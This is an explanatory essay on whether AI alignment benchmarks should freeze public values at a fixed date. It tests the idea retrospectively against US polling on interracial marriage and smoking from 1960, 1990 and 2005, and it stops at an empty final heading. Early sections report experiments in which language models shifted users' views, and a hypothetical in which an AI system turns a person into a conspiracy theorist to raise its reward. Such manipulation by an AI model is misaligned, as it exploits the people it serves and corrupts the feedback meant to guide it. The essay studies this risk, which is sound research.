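# What a freeze on public values in 1960, 1990 or 2005 would have locked in

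## What freezing public values means and how the past can test it

A values freeze is a decision to adopt the public values measured at one date as the standard from then on. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems act in line with what people want or value. If a developer wants a chatbot's answers to match the public's values, someone has to choose which year's values to use. One proposal is to use the public's values from before chatbots could influence them, which in practice means about 2022. The snapshot is the set of survey answers or other records of opinion from the freeze date. It serves as a public-values benchmark when a developer or regulator uses it to judge whether an AI system's answers or conduct match what the public values.

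Nobody can yet know how a snapshot of public values from 2022 will look in 2060, but we can check how earlier snapshots would have held up. In this retrospective test, we imagine that someone froze public values in 1960, 1990 or 2005, and compare what they would have stored with what people later told pollsters. The thought experiment uses real polling data, and since most of the long opinion series are American, its results hold mainly for the United States.

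### Why anyone would fix a date

Researchers already measure AI systems against opinion polls. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) used 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, each with about a hundred multiple-choice questions and usually thousands of respondents. It compared language models' answers with those of the US public and of 60 demographic groups. Training also depends on people's opinions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the most common method of alignment, people compare a model's outputs and the developer trains the model towards the ones those people prefer. In both cases the standard comes from a particular period, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately.

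Influence can also run from the machine to the public. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite experiments in which language models shifted their users' views. A developer who keeps updating the standard to current opinion may therefore end up measuring AI systems against opinions that AI systems helped to form. Hence the appeal of a cut-off. ChatGPT, the chatbot from the company OpenAI, became available to the wider public on 30 November 2022, as *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values* (2026) notes, and surveys from before that day record a public with little experience of such systems. (It was hardly a public untouched by algorithms, since recommender systems had been choosing people's videos and news for years.)

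The closest formal counterpart to a values freeze concerns one person's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes ways an AI system could score its actions when those preferences change. A system that maximises "real-time reward" adds up the scores the person would give each action at the time it is taken. A system that maximises "initial reward" uses the scores the person would have given at the start, however late the action comes. A values freeze amounts to applying the initial-reward rule to a whole population.

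In their example, an AI system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him the right material. Bob would initially score this at −100, but once converted, he scores each further round of it at +100. Over more than two steps, a system that maximises real-time reward will convert him, because the later scores outweigh the first. A system that maximises initial reward will leave him alone, which illustrates the case for a freeze.

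If Bob instead starts as a conspiracy theorist, the initial-reward rule requires the system to keep him one, and to push him back if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". The rule is the same in both stories and only the starting state differs, so the merit of freezing depends heavily on which values are frozen. The researchers also consider scoring actions by the preferences a person would have had without the AI. This rule would allow ordinary change, but applying it requires knowing how opinion would have moved without chatbots, which no poll can measure. Each of the eight rules they compared either encouraged influence that people might not want or made the system too cautious to be of much use.

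### How the worry about lock-in arose

In the language-model literature, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) named this worry "value-lock" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Social movements work partly by changing language: they coin terms, contest old descriptions and draw attention to events that the existing record neglects. A product built on text from before such a change keeps the older usage. For example, as the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and also returned to articles on earlier incidents. A model trained before those edits would have learned from less complete coverage. Bender, Gebru and colleagues doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up. Under a values freeze, the developer would keep the old standard deliberately, even if retraining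 became cheap.

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) took up the point later that year in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, writing that a model trained on the language of one moment risks "enshrining temporary values and norms". They imagine a chatbot that defines a family as a man and a woman who marry and have children, and they recall that English speakers used to call any doctor or lawyer "he" by default. They claim both that the model falls behind and that, by repeating old categories to millions of people, it makes those categories harder to change. The second effect is entrenchment, in which a frozen standard slows or stops change in opinion or law. The evidence they cite concerns only the first claim. Models did worse on text from after their training period, and newer training data improved matters where a larger model alone did not. They describe a plausible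 mechanism for entrenchment but cite no measurement of it.

The philosopher William MacAskill gave lock-in a much larger meaning in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He worries about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well as a person. Software does not age and anyone can copy it exactly, so whoever controlled such systems might keep one set of values in force indefinitely. Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, quotes this argument at length and disputes it. He points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive their members by centuries, and their values change anyway. MacAskill also describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people must lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in of values. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to do so is itself a danger of the same kind.

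Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) defines global value lock-in more strictly. It happens at a certain time if many different values might have come to guide powerful actors before then, but for at least millions of years afterwards only a much smaller set is likely to guide them. The essay claims that AGI would make this feasible but says little about how likely it is. Part of its argument is that states have changed course because rulers died, younger voters succeeded older ones, foreign armies invaded or new technology favoured new habits, whereas institutions run by durable machines could escape most of these pressures.

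A public-values benchmark for chatbots is far smaller in scale, and the company that adopts it can drop it the following year. But like the larger scenario, it has no built-in way to revise the values. Forethought allows that stability might be good if it left room for endorsed sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection, but a strict values freeze leaves no room for them.

### Four things a freeze could fix

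Work on alignment is often vague about what "values" are. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a review of 94 papers on the subject by Smart and colleagues. In 79% of the papers, the writers gave no definition or description of values, and in 82% they used people's preferences as a proxy. This vagueness matters in practice for a freeze, because quite different things could be frozen and some would become outdated faster than others.

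The simplest is the majority verdict, which is the answer more than half of respondents gave to each question. An AI system held to it would give the same answer whether the majority was 51% or 95%. Weidinger and colleagues describe a related technical problem, in which a language model that always picks the likeliest next word can end up expressing only the most common view.

A developer could instead store the whole distribution of opinion, meaning the share of people who gave each answer, perhaps broken down by group. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* uses distributions of this kind. Minority views stay on the record, but at their old size. If support for a view later grows from 30% to 60%, the benchmark still records 30%.

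Many attitudes rest on factual beliefs. Two neighbours may agree that it is wrong to endanger bystanders but disagree about a factory's fumes because one of them thinks the fumes are harmless. If that neighbour is wrong, freezing their attitude also freezes the mistake, even though both neighbours have the same values. In principle, a developer could correct the factual beliefs and keep the values. But polls seldom record the two separately, so someone would have to guess how respondents in the freeze year would have answered if they had known more.

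The policies people would accept can differ from their moral views, since people often tolerate in law what they would not approve of in a friend. A 2025 Gallup poll found that 64% of Americans considered gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable, while 68% approved of legal same-sex marriage. The four-point difference is small and may be partly noise. Still, an AI system would need answers to the moral question to judge conduct, and to the legal question to advise a legislator.

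Some writers would freeze none of these. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) holds that preferences come in layers, from passing wants to lasting commitments, and that a snapshot of what people want can misrepresent their lasting commitments. *Position* (2026) argues that AI should serve the values people aspire to rather than the preferences they reveal, and that neither the OECD's principles nor the European Union's AI Act obliges anyone to reproduce users' existing preferences. One objection is that someone has to interpret those aspirations, and the public may not trust whoever does, whereas anyone can check a benchmark against a published poll.

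### Running the retrospective test

The tester picks a freeze date and looks for the nearest survey, which may be years away or may not exist. Surveys also record only answers to questions that somebody thought to ask. Gallup has asked Americans each May since 2001 whether they find various kinds of behaviour morally acceptable, but it added changing one's gender to the list only in 2021, so a 2005 freeze based on that list would have had no entry on the subject.

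Next the tester finds a later survey that put the same question in the same words to the same kind of sample. If the wording differs, the comparison is doubtful from the start. With a matched pair in hand, the rest is subtraction:

lock-in gap = share holding the view at the later date − share holding it at the freeze date

The result, in percentage points, is positive if the view gained support and negative if it lost support. The last check is for a verdict flip, where the majority view at the freeze date later became the minority view.

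American opinion on medical research using stem cells from human embryos has shifted, but the majority view has stayed the same. Gallup found that a little more than half of Americans considered it morally acceptable in 2001, and 63% did in 2025. With 2001 as the freeze date, the lock-in gap is about ten points. A benchmark frozen then would still give the current answer if it stored only the majority verdict, but would understate acceptance by that gap if it stored the distribution.

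Suppose that 58% of adults at the freeze date think shops should close on Sundays, and that thirty years later 41% think so. The gap is 41 − 58 = −17 points, and the verdict has flipped. The size of the gap doesn't determine whether the verdict flips. If support for a view rises from 55% to 90%, the gap is 35 points but the verdict stays the same. If support falls from 52% to 48%, the verdict flips even though the gap is only four points. On some questions there is no majority to flip. In 2025, 49% of Gallup's respondents called abortion morally acceptable and 40% did not.

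### Error, wording and order

Pollsters question a sample of people to estimate the views of a whole population, so every percentage carries sampling error. For a simple random sample of n people of whom a share p give some answer, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), or about three points either way for a thousand respondents split evenly. A lock-in gap compares two samples, each with its own error, so the margin on the difference between two samples of that size is about 4.4 points. If both stem-cell polls were that large, a ten-point gap is well beyond what chance would produce, but the invented drop from 52% to 48% could be due to chance alone. Real polls weight their respondents to match the population, which usually widens the margins somewhat. Subgroups have wider margins because they contain fewer people. The margin on a single figure is about six points with 250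 people, and Gallup warns that its results for separate age groups vary from survey to survey for this reason.

The wording of a poll question can change the result even when nobody has changed their mind. In 2025, 56% of Americans told Gallup that the death penalty was morally acceptable, and in separate polling 53% favoured it for people convicted of murder. Sampling error could account for the difference, but the first question was about the morality of a practice and the second was about support for it as a punishment for a specific crime. A tester who took the freeze-date figure from one question and the later figure from the other could not separate the effect of the wording from the change in opinion. Using identical wording doesn't fully solve the problem, because what words call to mind changes over several decades.

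The question-order effect is a change in survey answers caused by the questions asked just before. If a pollster asks whether adults should be free to run their own lives, and then whether some private habit should be legal, more people will probably say yes to the second question than if the first had been about protecting children. In a long series, moving an old question to a new place can therefore produce a jump in the results even if nobody has changed their mind. Gallup's list has grown since 2001, adding pornography in 2011 and sex between teenagers in 2013, so the older items now appear alongside new ones. Pollsters can randomize the order for each respondent, which stops any one item from always coming before another but cannot undo the effect of a longer list.

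### What a gap does not establish

A lock-in gap measures change in public values, but it does not by itself show that the earlier view was wrong or that anyone was persuaded. Opinion also changes through cohort replacement, as older generations die and younger ones with different views take their place.

Moral values can change without improving, but it is easy to assume that later values are better. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) observes that moral attitudes have changed on many issues within a few decades, and concludes that humanity's moral development is probably unfinished. That conclusion sounds reasonable, but the word "development" already implies a direction. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) build the direction into their scoring in *ProgressGym*. They trained language models on historical texts, one set for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, and in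 a test of how well an AI system anticipates moral progress, they give more weight to resemblance to later centuries. This choice is natural for someone thinking of the abolition of slavery, but it would also count a century of moral decline as progress if that century were the most recent.

Gallup's review of its own figures leaves open whether the growing acceptance of personal choice is an improvement. It notes that some Americans see a release from outdated expectations, while others see a society losing norms that it needs. Showing that the American public of 2001 was mistaken about stem cells would require an argument about embryos and patients, and the same argument would be needed if the poll result had never changed.

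## 1960: marriage between Black and white Americans

Gallup first asked Americans about marriage between Black and white people in September 1958, when 4% approved and 94% disapproved. By July 2021, 94% approved. Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021) calls this one of the largest changes in public opinion in the firm's history. The series suits a retrospective test well because it has readings near all three freeze dates: 1960, 1990 and 2005.

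### The series and its wording

Joseph Carroll's *Most Americans Approve of Interracial Marriages* (2007), a Gallup report, lists every reading up to that year. Approval was 20% in 1968, 29% in 1972, 36% in 1978, 43% in 1983, 48% in both 1991 and 1994, 64% in 1997 and 76% in 2004. Later polls found 86% in 2011, 87% in 2013 and 94% in 2021. Gallup doesn't seem to have published a newer figure. *Interracial cooperation in the United States*, which the Brookings Institution wrote with Gallup and released in early 2026, still uses the 2021 figure.

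Gallup has changed the wording of its question over time. According to the notes to Carroll's table, it asked about marriage between "white and colored people" in 1958, between "whites and non-whites" from 1968 to 1978, and between "blacks and whites" after that. The body of the same report gives "non-whites" as the 1958 wording, so the wording for that year is uncertain. "Non-white" covers more people than "Black", and a respondent in 1968 may have been thinking of an Asian spouse. The changes in wording could therefore account for some of the rise between 1958 and 1983, but they are very unlikely to explain more than a small part of a 90-point difference.

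A change in the survey may explain a small part of the jump from 48% to 64% between 1994 and 1997. Gallup did the 1994 interviews in three days and spread the 1997 ones over eight weeks, which suggests a different kind of survey, perhaps with different questions around this one. Questions asked earlier in the interview could have raised the 1997 figure by a few points. But Gallup still found 65% in 2002.

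### What each freeze would have stored

The table takes the survey nearest to each freeze date and compares its approval figure with the 94% of 2021.

| Freeze date | Nearest survey | Approved | Disapproved | No opinion | Lock-in gap to 2021 | Verdict flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | September 1958 | 4% | 94% | 3% | +90 points | Yes |
| 1990 | June 1991 | 48% | 42% | 10% | +46 points | No majority to flip |
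| 2005 | June 2004 | 76% | 19% | 5% | +18 points | No |

A benchmark frozen in 1960 would have recorded almost the exact reverse of today's opinion. In 1978, 54% of Americans still disapproved, so a benchmark that stored only the majority verdict would still have matched a new poll eighteen years after the freeze. If it had also stored the percentages, the same poll would have shown that it overstated disapproval by 40 points.

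The result for the 1990 freeze depends on which poll is used. In the 1991 poll, a plurality approved, but not a majority, and their lead was only six points. If Gallup interviewed about a thousand people, the 95% margin of error on that lead is also about six points, because each person who switches sides moves both figures. Nobody freezing values in 1990 could have used a 1991 poll, however. The latest Gallup figures then available were from 1983, when more people disapproved (50%) than approved (43%). With that survey as the snapshot, the lock-in gap to 2021 grows to 51 points.

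By 2005 most Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people, as they still do. But a freeze that year would have locked in a distribution of opinion that is now outdated. A chatbot that reproduced the 2004 answers in proportion would express disapproval about one time in five, while at most 6% of Americans disapproved in 2021.

Cohort replacement explains only part of this change. Gallup's *Record-High 86% Approve of Black-White Marriages* compared the same age cohorts in 1991 and 2011 and found that approval had risen by at least 30 points in each. It concluded that people changing their minds probably mattered more than the deaths of older Americans. A freeze in 1990 would therefore have preserved answers that many respondents would no longer have given twenty years later.

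### Loving v. Virginia

The law changed long before most of the public approved of interracial marriage. Virginia's statutes automatically voided any marriage between "a white person and a colored person" and punished those who entered one with one to five years in prison. The Lovings, a white man and a woman whom the statutes classed as "colored", challenged them. The U.S. Supreme Court counted 16 states, including Virginia, that still had such bans. On 12 June 1967, it ruled in *Loving v. Virginia* that the bans violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantees of due process and equal protection of the laws. A year later, 73% of Americans told Gallup that they disapproved of interracial marriage.

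If a rule had obliged the justices to follow a public-values benchmark instead of the Constitution, they would almost certainly have let the bans stand based on a 1960 snapshot showing 94% disapproval. A 1968 poll would have led to the same result.

The case is less clear if the benchmark records views about the law instead of personal approval. In January 1965, Gallup found that 48% of adults approved of laws that made marriage between Black and white people a crime and 46% disapproved, a difference well within sampling error. Justices who went by the larger share would have kept the bans, but those who required majority support for a ban would not have found it. The figure closest to 1960 comes from HumanProgress' *Declining racist attitudes*, which reports that only 38% of white Americans opposed such laws in 1963. A 1960 poll on the legal question would therefore probably have favoured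 Virginia too, though by much less than the 94% suggests.

Approval took another thirty years after the ruling to pass 50%, and Alabama's voters removed their state's unenforceable ban only in 2000. Views on the law shifted sooner than personal approval. In 1989 the General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey of American adults, asked about the law using two wordings, each answered by roughly 500 people. In the item coded *forbdmar*, 18% thought the law should "forbid" marriage between Black and white people and 78% thought it should not. In *allowmar*, 30% thought the law should not "allow" it and 65% thought it should. (These percentages come from unweighted counts and include people who didn't know.) Forbidding something and not allowing it are the same in law, so the twelve-point difference in opposition shows how much one verb can affect the answers. With either wording, a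 1990 benchmark would have had a clear majority for legality but not for approval.

### Whose opinion the snapshot records

Americans were evenly divided on criminal bans in 1965, but opinion differed by region. Among white Southerners, 72% approved of the bans and 24% disapproved. Among white people elsewhere, 42% approved and 52% disapproved. Nearly three in ten Black Southerners also approved of the bans, as did one in seven Black Americans elsewhere.

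The difference by race was larger. In the 1968 poll, 56% of Black respondents approved of marriage between whites and non-whites, compared with 17% of white respondents. The national figure was 20%, close to the white figure, because most of the population was white. Most Black Americans already held the view that became the national majority view in 1997, but it would have counted as a fringe position in a benchmark of national opinion.

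Giving Black and white respondents equal weight would have raised approval in 1968 to only about 37%. To get a majority for approval, a developer would have had to give Black respondents about 85% of the weight. Storing each group's opinion separately would at least have kept the disagreement on record, but this was impossible for a 1960 freeze. Gallup's 1958 figures show 4% approval both nationally and among white people, but there are none for Black respondents, for whom Gallup could not report reliable estimates until 1968.

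In 1991, the result of a freeze still depended on whose values were sampled. Black respondents approved by 70% to 19%, while white respondents were almost evenly divided, at 44% to 45%. Approval was 60% in the West and 33% in the South, and 64% among adults under 30 and 27% among those aged 50 or over. A developer who froze the values of young Westerners would have come much closer to the opinion of 2021 than one who froze those of older Southerners, but could not have known this in advance. By 2021 the choice of sample hardly mattered, since 93% of white adults and 96% of non-white adults approved.

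Opinion varied just as much between countries as between groups within the United States. In 1968 Gallup asked people in the United States and twelve other countries whether they approved of marriage between whites and non-whites. Disapproval was 72% in the United States (Gallup's long-term table has 73% for that year), but 25% in France, 23% in the Netherlands and 21% in Sweden. It was between 34% and 36% in Finland, Switzerland and Greece. In Austria, Canada, West Germany, Norway, Uruguay and Great Britain, more people disapproved than approved, but by much smaller margins than in the United States.

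These figures show that disapproval was less common in some other countries in the 1960s than in the United States. They are weaker evidence that Swedes were more tolerant in practice, because few non-white people lived in Sweden at the time and it is easy to approve of a marriage one never expects to see. A company that wanted one benchmark for all thirteen countries would also have had to decide how to weight them. Weighting by population would have pulled the result towards disapproval because the American population was so large, while weighting countries equally would have given the United States one-thirteenth of the total.

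### What an approval figure leaves out

It is easy to tell a pollster that you approve of a marriage, so marriage rates are a useful comparison with the poll. According to the Brookings report, 3% of married couples in the United States were interracial in 1980 and 10% in 2015. Pew Research Center's *Intermarriage in the U.S. 50 Years After Loving v. Virginia* (2017) found that 17% of people who married in 2015 had a spouse of a different race or ethnicity. Most of these couples were not Black and white, and the largest group was couples with one Hispanic and one white spouse. In the early 2000s, a clear majority of the public approved of marriage between Black and white people, but Gallup cited Census Bureau estimates that fewer than 1% of American marriages were of this kind.

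Respondents may have been sincere despite these low numbers. People marry those they meet, and many Americans meet few people of another race where they live and work. The numbers are also rising. In the survey behind the Brookings report, about 35% of people under 30 who had a spouse or long-term partner were in an interracial relationship, compared with 14% of those aged 70 or over. Only 5% of the people Gallup invited took part in that survey, so the exact figures are uncertain.

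Questions about the respondent's own family show more opposition and change the result for 1990. Using the General Social Survey, Pew Research Center reports that 63% of non-Black Americans in 1990 said they would oppose a close relative marrying a Black person, compared with 30% in 2000 and 14% in 2016. The survey changed how it recorded race in 2000, so the groups are not perfectly comparable. Freezing this item in 1990 would have locked in majority opposition that later became a small minority, a verdict flip with a lock-in gap of −49 points. At nearly the same date, Gallup's general question showed a narrow plurality in favour. If a parent asked a chatbot for advice about a daughter's engagement, it isn't obvious which of the two items the chatbot should follow.

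Many Americans who do not oppose marriage between Black and white people are not enthusiastic about it either. Using the General Social Survey, Djamba and Kimuna (2014) found that 54% of Black Americans favoured a close relative marrying a white person, while only 26% of white Americans favoured a close relative marrying a Black person. Gallup had measured general approval at 87% in 2013. The figures are compatible because the General Social Survey offers a neutral answer, which many people choose. When Pew asked in 2017 whether more marriages between people of different races were good for society, 39% said they were good, 9% said they were bad and 52% said they made little difference. Much of the near-unanimous approval may reflect a belief that other people's marriages are nobody else's business, which is different from welcoming them. That belief is still a real value, and arguably the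 one a benchmark should use.

Respondents may also adjust their answers to look better to an interviewer or to themselves. The Brookings researchers raise this problem with their own questions about race in friendship and business, and treat their estimates of discrimination as lower bounds. If disapproval of interracial marriage became more embarrassing to admit between 1958 and 2021, private opinion changed by less than 90 points, though nobody knows how much less.

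Psychologists have tried to measure attitudes without relying on self-reports. *How Do Americans Really Feel about Interracial Couples?*, by Skinner and Rae, describes an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair images or words. Black and white participants took longer to pair positive words with interracial couples than with same-race couples, but multiracial participants did not. Wang, Schubert and Quadflieg (2020), in *Behavioral and neural evidence for an evaluative bias*, found that both Black and white Americans judged everyday scenes, such as two people chatting, less favourably when one person was Black and the other white. Their first experiment had only 44 participants from each group.

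There is less evidence of a stronger reaction, disgust. Skinner and Hudac (2017), in *Yuck, You Disgust Me!*, reported that pictures of interracial couples increased activity in the insula, a brain region they associate with disgust. The insula is also active in many other states, so this is at best indirect evidence of disgust. Watanabe and Laurent's three follow-up studies, in *Disgust toward interracial couples*, had mixed results. In one, the effect appeared only among people who were easily disgusted in general.

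Even if this delay were reliable, it would not show what people value. Someone can be slower to pair a couple with the word "love" and still believe, on reflection, that the couple has the right to marry. A developer who wanted to store such reactions alongside survey answers would also have no data from before 1998, when psychologists introduced the implicit association test.

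## 1960: smoking and what people believed about it

In May 1960, Gallup asked Americans whether cigarette smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer, and 50% said yes, 28% said no and 21% had no opinion. On heart disease, 34% said yes, 38% said no and 28% had no opinion. *Nine of Ten Americans View Smoking as Harmful*, Moore's 1999 Gallup report, gives these figures and Gallup's smoking rates. The rate closest to 1960 is from 1957, when 42% of adults had smoked in the past week.

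Views about smoking rested partly on a claim that a laboratory could test, whereas disapproval of interracial marriage did not rest on any single claim of that kind. A 1960 freeze would therefore have preserved a factual mistake about smoking along with people's values. In a factual correction, people change their judgments because they learn something about the world, but they still care about the same things. In a value change, they come to care about different things, or weigh them differently, without changing their beliefs about the facts.

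### Belief from 1954 to 1990

Most Americans had heard that smoking might cause lung cancer long before they believed that it did. In June 1954, 90% told Gallup that they had recently heard or read the claim, but only 39% believed it. *North American Public Opinion on Health and Smoking* (Duch, Tedin and Williams, 2018) collects the polls that followed. Belief reached 50% in the summer of 1957, after the American Cancer Society published a report on the subject, and then hardly moved for six years. It was 47% in 1962 and 53% in July 1963.

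In 1964 a committee advising the Surgeon General, the US government's chief public-health doctor, concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. By March of that year, belief had risen to 62%. It was about 70% in the early 1970s, 81% in 1977 and 94% in 1990. (Accounts of the 1969 poll disagree: Moore gives 70%, Duch and colleagues give 67%, and Blizzard (2004), in *U.S. Smoking Habits Have Come a Long Way, Baby*, gives 64%.)

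With 1960 as the freeze date, the lock-in gap to 1990 is +44 points for lung cancer and +51 points for heart disease, which 85% of Americans blamed on smoking in 1990. Neither change reversed a clear majority. A chatbot that reproduced the 1960 answers in proportion would have told only half of its users that smoking causes lung cancer. A chatbot that always gave the most common answer would have been right about lung cancer and wrong about heart disease. On heart disease, "no" led by four points, only just more than the margin of error of about three points for Gallup's sample of about 3,000 people.

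Smokers were slower than non-smokers to accept the evidence. *Trends in Public Beliefs, Attitudes, and Opinions About Smoking*, a chapter of the Surgeon General's 1989 report, cites a federal survey from autumn 1964 in which 53% of smokers and 75% of non-smokers thought smoking was definitely or probably a major cause of lung cancer. About four in ten adults smoked, so the people with the strongest reason to reject the evidence made up a large part of any national snapshot of public opinion.

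Canadian opinion followed a similar path. After Duch and colleagues allocated the qualified answers, 38% of Canadians in 1954 believed that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer and 37% did not. In June 1963, 54% believed it, almost the same as the American figure a month later. Canada then fell behind for a while: in 1971, 58% of Canadians believed it, compared with 71% of Americans. By 1996–97, 97% of Canadians agreed that smoking could cause lung cancer. A Canadian freeze in 1960 would therefore have locked in much the same mistake. This only weakly confirms the American result, because Canadians and Americans read and watched much of the same news.

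### The tobacco industry's part in the doubt

By 1960 the cigarette companies had spent six years trying to keep the public unsure whether smoking caused lung cancer. On 4 January 1954, the main American manufacturers ran a full-page advertisement, *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers*, in more than 400 newspapers. They claimed that the authorities disagreed about the causes of lung cancer and that there was no proof that smoking was one of them. They also announced an industry-funded research committee. In 1969 someone at the manufacturer Brown & Williamson summed up the strategy in an internal memo: "Doubt is our product." A federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled in 2006 that the major companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking.

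Nobody can measure the effect of the 1954 advertisement from Gallup's series, because the firm first asked its lung-cancer question between 9 and 14 January 1954, within ten days after the advertisement.

Poll answers from the 1960s are consistent with the campaign having worked. In January 1965, a year after the Surgeon General's committee reported, the polling firm Harris asked whether smoking was a major cause of lung cancer, a minor cause, or whether science could not yet tell. According to Duch and colleagues' tables, 40% called it a major cause and 39% said science could not yet tell. In 1969, 27% still said so.

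Doubt could also have arisen without the industry. Smokers had a motive to disbelieve bad news, and few people knew how statistics could establish the cause of a disease. The Surgeon General's 1989 chapter lists advertising, public relations and lobbying among the things that might have interfered with accurate beliefs, but calls the empirical evidence for this "sparse". It is reasonable to think that the companies slowed acceptance, given how hard they tried, but these polls cannot show by how much.

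An interested party can also shape a snapshot of public opinion by paying for the poll. In Michigan in 1986, a survey for two health charities found that 82% of adults favoured restrictions on smoking in public places. Two months later, a survey for the state's tobacco and candy distributors found that 82% wanted the legislature to refrain from further restrictions. The state health department attributed the contradiction to differences in wording and methods. Health campaigners used the same technique. That year the American Medical Association told people that it supported a ban on cigarette advertising before asking for their view, and about two-thirds agreed with it. In two polls the following year without such an introduction, 49% and 55% supported a ban.

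A 1960 freeze would therefore have preserved opinions that the tobacco industry had been working to influence. Choosing a date before one source of influence appears does not remove the effects of earlier ones.

### Support for bans came later

In 1964, 52% of Americans thought that fewer places should allow smoking, and by 1975, 70% did. Fewer places allowed it by then, so people in 1975 were asking for stricter limits than people in 1964. Total bans were much less popular. From 1987 Gallup asked about particular kinds of places and offered three answers: set aside smoking areas, ban smoking totally, or have no restrictions. For restaurants, 17% chose a total ban in 1987, 30% in 1990, 40% in 1999 and 54% in 2005, the first majority Gallup found.

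| View | Early reading | 1986–1990 | 1999–2001 | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking is a cause of lung cancer | 50% (1960) | 94% (1990) | 92% (1999) | – |
| Second-hand smoke harms other people | 46% (1974) | 81% (1986–87) | 85% (2001) | 87% (2015) |
| Ban smoking totally in restaurants | – | 17% (1987), 30% (1990) | 40% (1999) | 54% (2005) |
| Make smoking illegal in all public places | – | – | 39% (2001) | 62% (2019) |
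| Make smoking illegal everywhere | – | 14% (1990) | – | 25% (2018) |

Pollsters changed the wording of the question about second-hand smoke several times, so its row shows that the figure rose, but not exactly how much. Total bans in other places stayed less popular than a total ban in restaurants. In 2010, 44% wanted a total ban in workplaces and 36% wanted one in hotels and motels, according to *Tobacco and Smoking*, an archived set of Gallup tables.

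Gallup's *For First Time, Majority in U.S. Supports Public Smoking Ban* (2011) reported that 59% of Americans wanted to outlaw smoking in all public places, up from 39% in 2001. Riffkin's *Americans Favor Ban on Smoking in Public, but Not Total Ban* put support as low as 31% in 2003, and Gallup still found it at around 40% in 2007. A rise of nearly 20 points in four years is surprisingly fast. McCarthy, writing for Gallup in 2015, warned that changes in the survey since 2011 rule out a strict comparison with 2007 and earlier. One known difference is that Gallup asked in 2007, but not in 2011, about restaurants, hotels, workplaces and bars, with separate smoking areas as an option. If those questions came first, they may have lowered support for a ban by reminding people of a compromise (a question-order effect).

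The 2011 majority was also the first only under that wording of the question. In 1987, 55% told Gallup they favoured "a complete ban on smoking in all public places". Marist Poll's *Time Machine* lists earlier Roper polls that found 51% in favour of a public ban in 1976 and 41% in 1982. In 1987 many people evidently preferred a ban to no restrictions, but preferred separate smoking areas to a ban. A snapshot from that year would have shown majority support for banning smoking in public or overwhelming support for smoking areas, depending on which question the developer used.

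The most recent poll on banning smoking in all public places seems to be Gallup's from July 2019, which found 62% support, a figure Marist Poll also reports. In November 2024, Pew Research Center asked about manners rather than law, and 77% of adults said it was rarely or never acceptable to smoke around other people in public.

### Correction or change of heart?

Bans became more popular well after most people knew that smoking was dangerous. In 1990, 94% of Americans believed that it caused lung cancer, but only 30% wanted a total ban in restaurants. Someone can know that smoking kills smokers and still think that adults may take that risk, and the evidence that matters most for a ban is about secondhand smoke. The delay therefore doesn't show that the facts changed first and the values followed.

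The Surgeon General first named second-hand smoke as a health hazard in 1972, and concluded in 1986 that it caused disease, including lung cancer, in healthy non-smokers. More Americans came to believe it was harmful over the same period. In a 1974 Roper poll for the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, 46% thought that smoking was hazardous to non-smokers' health and 48% did not. In a federal survey in 1986–87, 81% said that second-hand smoke was harmful.

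A simple model shows how this could change someone's mind about a ban without changing their values. Suppose that a person supports a restriction when

harm to others × weight on health > burden on smokers × weight on freedom

The two weights are the person's values, and the other terms are beliefs about the world. Someone in 1960 who believed that smoking did no harm to others would have opposed every restriction of this kind, however much they cared about health. If they later learned that the harm was real, they might support a ban without changing either weight. The burden can change too, since a ban inconveniences fewer people when fewer people smoke.

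The fall in smoking explains very little of the rise in support for banning smoking in restaurants. In 1987, 7% of smokers and 23% of people who had never smoked wanted a total ban. If everyone had answered as the never-smokers did, support would still have been less than half of the 54% that Gallup found in 2005.

Beliefs about second-hand smoke explain more, though probably not everything. The share of Americans who thought it harmful was already around 80% in 1987 and could not rise much further. But the share who called it "very harmful" to adults rose from 36% in 1994 to 53% in 2005, while support for a total ban in restaurants rose from 38% to 54%. The two trends match less closely between those years, because the "very harmful" figure reached 55% in 1997 and fell to 43% in 1999. Some people may also have learned that smoke drifts out of smoking areas, which would be another factual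 correction, but these polls did not cover it.

Opinions about bars are harder to explain by harm alone. In 2005 only 29% of Americans wanted a total smoking ban in bars, 25 points fewer than wanted one in restaurants, although a bartender breathes the same smoke as a waiter. People may have thought that customers who choose a bar accept the smoke, or that smoking belongs there.

Growing annoyance at smoke is another sign that values moved. In 1964, 46% of adults found it annoying to be near someone who was smoking, and by 1986, 69% were annoyed by other people's smoke. Annoyance can reflect worry about health, but also a lower tolerance for smells and bad manners. According to UC San Diego, the National Cancer Institute helped to shift tobacco control in the early 1990s from changing individuals' behaviour to changing social norms. The institute, like the tobacco industry, was therefore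 trying to influence what the public thought of smoking, although the institute had the evidence on its side.

Support for outlawing smoking altogether also rose, from 14% in 1990 to 25% in 2018. New facts about the danger to smokers probably did not cause this, since nearly everyone accepted the danger by 1990. The increase may be due partly to the fall in the number of smokers and partly to a greater willingness to restrict other people's choices. Still, three-quarters of Americans did not support outlawing smoking in 2018, and Gallup suggested they may be averse to total bans in general.

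My reading of this evidence would be too neat if it assigned a percentage to each cause.

To separate the causes properly, a pollster would have had to ask the same people, over many years, how harmful they thought second-hand smoke was and how much they valued smokers' freedom.

### Freezing only the values

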